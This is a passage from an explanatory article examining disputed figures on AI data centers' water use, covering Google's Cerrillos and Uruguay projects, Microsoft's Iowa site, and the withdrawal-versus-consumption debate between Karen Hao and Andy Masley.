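The comparison with SMAPA's supply gives a sense of scale, but the center would not have drawn on SMAPA's network. In its judgment on the project, Chile's Second Environmental Court (Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, 2024) describes three wells on the site, from which the developer had rights to pump groundwater. The developer had considered adding a treatment plant in case minerals in the "raw water" from the wells interfered with cooling. The judgment contradicts the book's statement that the center would take water directly from Cerrillos's public source, and casts doubt on the word "potable", which Hao kept in her explanation of the correction. Masley's 3 percent figure rests on the same misunderstanding, since pumping from these wells would not have raised demand on the municipal network.

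The project could still have strained the local water supply. The wells would have tapped the Santiago Central aquifer. That aquifer supplies a large part of the city's population (Belaich, 2026, *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*). The government had restricted new pumping rights there in 2005. In November 2019, while Google's application was under review, the government banned new rights because existing claims exceeded what the aquifer could sustain. Google's side could still pump because it had acquired older rights and moved them to the site.

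In January 2020 the national water directorate said it could not rule out that a predicted 60-centimeter drop in the water level would be a significant harm. A week later, after the environmental agency asked it to clarify, the directorate suggested that the previous owners had probably been using the same water rights already, in which case the project would change nothing, but it admitted that it had no field data to confirm this. The agency's regional commission approved the data center on 24 February.

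These documents support the residents' case better than either version of Hao's comparison, because they show that officials approved the data center without knowing whether its water source had enough to spare. That matters more than whether the center uses as much water as 88,000 people.

### What became of the project

Google had already given up the water-cooled design by the time the book came out. In February 2022 the developer asked to replace the cooling towers with air-cooled equipment, which would end its need for the wells, and the environmental agency agreed that the change required no new assessment. The municipality of Cerrillos and the other plaintiffs then dropped the lawsuit, except for one resident, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, who continued the case alone.

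She won in part on 26 February 2024. The court ruled that the agency's answer about air cooling had not changed the original permit, so the court still had to judge the plan to use groundwater. It found that the authorities should have considered the worst case for such a vulnerable aquifer, including climate change. It annulled part of the permit and suspended the rest until they had done so. Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024) put the planned investment at $200 million.

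In September 2024 Google withdrew the 2020 application. It said it would start again "from scratch" with air cooling at the same location, according to AméricaEconomía. Air cooling spares the aquifer but generally needs more electricity.

The project returned in 2026 under looser rules. Since January of that year, a site in Chile has been able to store up to 1,000 tonnes of flammable material without an environmental assessment, up from 80. OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026) reports that the new center would store about 696 tonnes of diesel for 44 generators. Together the generators could produce 120 megawatts, and a power plant needs an assessment at 3 megawatts, but the environmental agency accepted that they were only for backup. On 16 October, the agency ruled that the center, with 63 air coolers that use no water, could go ahead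 without an assessment.

MOSACAT and the Latin American Observatory of Environmental Conflicts had asked the agency to require an assessment because the new project had the same owner, investment and site as the old one. In August civil society groups had also asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile, accusing the previous government of tailoring the rules to data centers (Roa Núñez, 2026, *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*). The residents' campaign had stopped Google from pumping groundwater for cooling but had not kept the data center out of Cerrillos. When MOSACAT took its case to the regional council in November 2026, it objected to noise, heat and the risk that diesel would leak into the aquifer (El Ciudadano, 2026, *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos*).

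## The wider dispute over the book's account of AI and water

In December 2025 Hao also corrected a global forecast. In the hardback she wrote that by 2027 AI "could consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year, half of what the United Kingdom consumes. Her source was *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), by Li, Yang and colleagues, a study led from the University of California, Riverside. The study gives that figure (4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters) for water withdrawal, which is all water taken from a source, including water later returned. It estimates consumption, the water not returned, at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic meters, about a tenth as much.

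### Withdrawal and consumption

Power plants account for most of the gap. Many boil water to drive a turbine, then cool the steam with more water, often from a river. Most of the cooling water flows back and a little evaporates. Li and colleagues used American averages of 43.8 liters withdrawn and 3.1 liters consumed per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Cooling inside a data center takes far less water, but most of it evaporates. They assumed that this cooling withdraws 1.2 liters per kilowatt-hour, of which 1.0 evaporates.

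They applied these rates to a forecast that the world's AI servers would use 85 to 134 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2027, and added 10 percent for the buildings' other equipment.

| Billion cubic meters in 2027 | Withdrawal | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling at data centers | 0.11–0.16 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Power plants | 4.10–6.46 | 0.29–0.46 |
| Total | 4.2–6.6 | 0.38–0.60 |

Only about 2.5 percent of the withdrawal would take place at data centers. Experts disagree about whether the rest belongs in the total. Li and colleagues hold data centers accountable for it, as is usual with carbon emissions. The computing researcher Jonathan Koomey told Molly Taft of WIRED, in an article reprinted by Undark (2025), that he is increasingly convinced it should not count, because people rarely count it for other industries. Either rule is defensible as long as both sides of a comparison follow it.

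In her new paragraph, Hao writes that AI "could use" the same number of gallons of "predominantly fresh water", or half the water "annually withdrawn in the UK". She accepts that "consume" was wrong, and she now mentions electricity generation as well as cooling. The paragraph is accurate, except that "half" fits only the low end of the range, and the high end is 78 percent of the British total. But most readers will take "use" to mean much the same as "consume", and Hao still leaves out the consumption estimate, which is in the next sentence of the study.

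Masley also objected that readers of the original passage could easily assume all 1.7 trillion gallons would be drinking water, because Hao had introduced the forecast with a remark about the "potable—yes, potable" water that servers need. He put the potable share at about 3 percent, but he based this on a forecast of 150 to 280 billion liters for cooling at all American data centers in 2028, when he needed one for AI worldwide in 2027. His estimate is still close to the roughly 2 percent that the study's own figures give if four-fifths of the cooling water is potable, as it was at Google in 2023, and power plants use almost no potable water. Hao's revised text refers to "fresh—even potable—water" but doesn't give the potable share.

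Masley goes too far when he describes the other 90 percent as returned "unaffected". Water may be returned at a lower quality, according to *Water use*, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. Withdrawal also shows how much an industry depends on a source that others need, which matters if a river runs low.

By late 2026 the forecast was mostly of historical interest. It was based on an electricity projection from October 2023, and later evidence suggests it could be too high or too low. Li and colleagues estimated that a medium-length request to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, evaporated about 2.2 milliliters of water at an average American data center. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, gives Google's 2025 figure of 0.26 milliliters for a typical text prompt to Gemini. But people now send many more prompts. A later forecast from the Lawrence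 Berkeley National Laboratory implies that AI in the United States alone could consume up to about 2 billion cubic meters in 2028, including water used by power plants. That is more than three times the top of the earlier range for the whole world in 2027.

Others besides Hao have confused the two measures. *Expert Assessment* compares the same withdrawal forecast with the yearly "consumption" of Denmark and Britain. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), a paper on sustainable AI published nine months after her correction, calls the forecast AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues normally use only for consumption.

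### Uruguay

Hao made no other changes to the chapter's passages on water, though Masley had objected to several. One is about a data center Google planned in Uruguay. Daniel Pena's lawsuit forced the environment ministry to release the project's water use figure, which it had treated as proprietary. The data center would take two million gallons a day from the drinking water supply, which Hao compares to the use of 55,000 people.

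Masley complained that this gives readers no sense of scale. The system that serves Montevideo's 1.7 million people supplies about 132 million gallons a day. He guessed that the center would use about 400,000 gallons a day, or 0.3 percent of that supply. To get this figure, he scaled down the planned amount based on Google's data centers in Oregon, as he had for Cerrillos. The full planned amount would be 1.5 percent of the supply. Nobody can test either figure, because late in 2023 Google switched to a design that needs no water for cooling and cut the project to a third of its original size.

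Even 1.5 percent is a small share of a city's water in a normal year, but Montevideo had none to spare in 2023. That was a drought year, and much of the city had salty tap water soon after the ministry released the figures. Hao's comparison with 55,000 people is also accurate, as far as anyone knows. Masley complains that she should have printed the city's total beside it, and doing so would have taken one sentence.

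His other objection is weaker. Hao wrote that more than 80 percent of Uruguay's fresh water goes to industry, in which she includes farming for export. Masley replied that the split is the same in "basically every country". Bamwor, a site that compiles country statistics, gives Uruguay's withdrawals in 2022 as 3,479 million cubic meters for agriculture, 604 million for industry and 424 million for municipal supply. Farms and industry took about 91 percent of the total, which supports Hao's figure. According to government figures Masley cites elsewhere, public supply took about 14 percent of fresh water in the United States in 2015, which fits his claim. But the claim does not hold for some other countries. IndexMundi, which republishes figures from the CIA's World Factbook, lists one country with a municipal share of 26 percent in 2017 and another with 48 percent.

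Masley also says the larger part goes to "industry and commercial buildings". But official statistics count shops and offices with homes, as Our World in Data explains, and in Uruguay the larger part goes overwhelmingly to farms. Hao's complaint was about who gets the water. She objects that most of the farms belong to multinationals that export their crops and pollute the country's rivers. That objection would apply even if every other country had the same split.

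### Iowa

Hao's main American example is West Des Moines, Iowa, where Microsoft ran the supercomputer that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. She writes that in one month of the training, during a drought, Microsoft's data centers consumed about 11.5 million gallons, 6 percent of the district's water. The figure, for July 2022, comes from *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft's water consumption*, an article by the Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Fingerhut (2023), who got it from the local water utility.

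Masley compared the volume with the water needed to grow corn. In the version of his post online in March 2026, he wrote that 0.1 inches of water over an acre is 27,154 gallons, so the data centers used as much water as 14 acres of corn, or 4 percent of an average Iowa corn farm. The US Geological Survey's *Rain and precipitation* gives 27,154 gallons as the volume of a full inch over an acre, so his acreage was too low by a factor of ten. By August his post gave about 70 acres, a fifth of a farm, based on corn's needs at the height of summer. At the 0.1 inches he first used, the figure would be about 140 acres.

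A fifth of one farm is still very little in a state with 23.5 million acres of harvested cropland, but the corn and the data centers draw on different water. USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture* shows that Iowa's farmers irrigate only about 1 percent of that acreage, so nearly all the corn depends on rain. Microsoft's water came from the utility that supplies the city's 68,000 residents, and removing 70 acres of corn would not have given that utility more water.

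In a 2022 document, the utility and the city government said they would consider further Microsoft data centers only if the company could "significantly reduce peak water usage", to protect the supply for homes and other businesses. The utility later called Microsoft a good partner that was working to use less water.

Hao's 6 percent figure is for July, which was close to the worst case. O'Brien and Fingerhut report that the data centers drew water for cooling only when the temperature passed about 85 degrees Fahrenheit, and Microsoft (2025) says its Iowa sites use water for less than 15 percent of the year. The share over a full year must therefore have been much lower. But the utility cared about the peak because it has to build its pumps and treatment plants for the worst weeks.

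### Small national totals and large local shares

Masley argues more broadly that AI uses very little water compared with other industries. In *The AI water issue is fake*, he calculates that in 2023 all American data centers, which mostly did work other than AI, consumed about 0.2 percent of the country's fresh water. Cooling alone consumed 50 million gallons a day, about 3 percent of what golf courses consume. That was 0.04 percent of the country's fresh water, a share he expects to reach 0.12 percent by 2030. He also considers individual use tiny, since making a sheet of paper takes as much water as about 2,550 chatbot prompts, even counting the water used at power plants.

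He makes a similar case for dry places. Arizona's data centers were expected to use 905 million gallons in 2025, while golf courses in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, use 29 billion a year. By his figures, data centers bring the county about 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon as golf courses do. He argues that anyone who opposes data centers there because of water should oppose all industry there, and perhaps Phoenix itself. This doesn't follow, because a dry city can want some industries and turn others away, and it may reasonably scrutinize a new user more closely than one it already depends on.

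These totals don't conflict with the 6 percent in Iowa. A national total can show whether AI is using up a country's water, and in the United States it plainly isn't. But water is heavy and expensive to move, so a surplus in one state does little for a town in another. A town needs to know what share of its own supply a data center will take, in which months, and how much is left. Shaolei Ren, one of the Riverside researchers, said in The Markup's *The secret water footprint of AI technology* (2023) that Google used more than a quarter of all the water in The Dalles, Oregon. The industry's effect on scarce water is also uneven. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites an estimate that the American West and Southwest have about 20 percent of the country's servers but about 70 percent of the industry's "water scarcity footprint", a measure that gives more weight to water from dry places.

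A data center's share of the local water supply does not show whether it causes harm, however. Google takes a large share in The Dalles, but Masley points out that its fees have paid for improvements to the water system there. He has found that a data center helped to raise the cost of water in one place, Newton County, Georgia, where Meta takes only about 2 percent of the supply but growing demand made expensive new infrastructure necessary sooner.

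Masley and Hao also disagree about drinking water. Hao often stresses that data centers draw on public supplies. Masley thinks this is usually good for residents, because treating water is cheap, at about a dollar per thousand gallons, and a big customer helps pay for pipes and treatment plants that everyone uses. This is a good argument where raw water is plentiful, but Masley accepts that added demand worsens shortages where it is scarce. Hao told the news program Democracy Now that people should worry about the distribution of data centers as well as the total, and she cited a Bloomberg analysis that found two-thirds of new ones going to water-scarce areas. Masley answers that data centers in such places often cool with air and that cities already know how to ration water among businesses, though his answer depends on a government that plans well and bargains hard.

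### "Philosophical differences"

Hao's first reply referred to "philosophical differences". Masley answered that three of his criticisms were not philosophical: her use of "consume", her omission of the potable share, and her reliance on the permitted maximum. On "consume", he wrote that if he put a water wheel in a river, nobody would say it consumed the river. Masley was right that all three were questions of fact or clear description. Hao later conceded the first, adjusted her wording on the second and rejected the third.

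Masley wants ecologists, economists and city officials to decide where data centers go, "not everyday voters shouting down local meetings with misleading statistics". Hao sympathizes with the voters at those meetings. In her view, a company wrongs a town by taking its water without its agreement, even if the town would hardly miss the water. Better figures could change how serious that wrong is, but they could not show that the town had agreed.

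Secrecy about data centers makes agreement harder. Few people in Iowa knew that OpenAI was training its most advanced model there until a Microsoft executive mentioned it in a speech, and a former mayor told O'Brien and Fingerhut that the company had been "pretty secretive". In Oregon, a city fought The Oregonian for months in 2022 to keep a Google data center's water use private as a "trade secret". Taft says Google began publishing its data centers' water use every year after the case. Masley needs this kind of disclosure as much as Hao does, because his estimates for Cerrillos and Uruguay depend on Google's figures for Oregon.

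### How others used the correction

Masley's side of the argument spread quickly. *There's plenty of water for data centers*, in the commentator Matt Yglesias's newsletter Slow Boring, called water "probably the last worry you should have about either water or AI". The AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, had already told Fox News readers that data centers use less water than golf courses, and it promoted one of Masley's posts about energy prices. By February 2026, the Prindle Institute (2026), which publishes on ethics, was writing about a genre of articles that tell readers they are wrong about AI and water. Two weeks after Hao's correction, The Intercept (2026) still introduced an interview about the book by saying that she reveals AI's "extreme water usage".

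Taft's article, from December 2025, is the most balanced of the longer responses. The experts she interviewed thought data centers' water use is less of a risk in many places than the public believes. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell, saw no national crisis in the near term but expected "a big problem" in places already short of water. Taft wrote that Hao's numbers were probably far off, but that a request to supply a single building with more water than a city's residents use is "still nothing to sneeze at". She also thought much of the anger over water is a judgment about whether AI is worth having. She found this partly fair, since no one claims that golf courses, which also use water, will remake society or put most people out of work.

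Alberto Romero starts from the same observation but is much harder on the critics. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water*, he argues that people choose water because it is a safe cause that everyone supports, is easier to picture than a kilowatt, and takes no expertise. He treats Masley as having settled the facts. He admires Hao's criticism of the companies and commends her for the correction, but he dislikes the new Cerrillos sentence because its tone is almost unchanged even though the number behind it is a thousand times smaller. That criticism is fair, but his theory of motives is harder to accept, because it would apply equally to someone whose well really is running dry. He also writes that the rest of Hao's data is correct as far as he can tell, which overlooks her second correction.

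Masley discussed the book again in July 2026 on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026). He said that about 97 percent of the water in Hao's global figure returns to its source, but the study implies 91 percent. His view of data centers was less sweeping than the title. He named noise and air pollution as real harms and criticized Elon Musk's data center for polluting poor neighborhoods that lacked the political power to resist. But he thought most towns benefit from data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, supplies them with about 10 percent of its water and collects some $1.3 billion a year in tax from them.

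He was also milder about Hao, saying that he had no hostility to her other work and worried that AI companies do behave as if they had "imperial ambitions". But he rejected the use of water as evidence, because he sees a town that accepts a data center as making a trade. He had picked up the book after readers who agreed with him about America asked about poorer countries and cited Hao's chapter. He told Bateman that he still did not know the answer for many of those countries.
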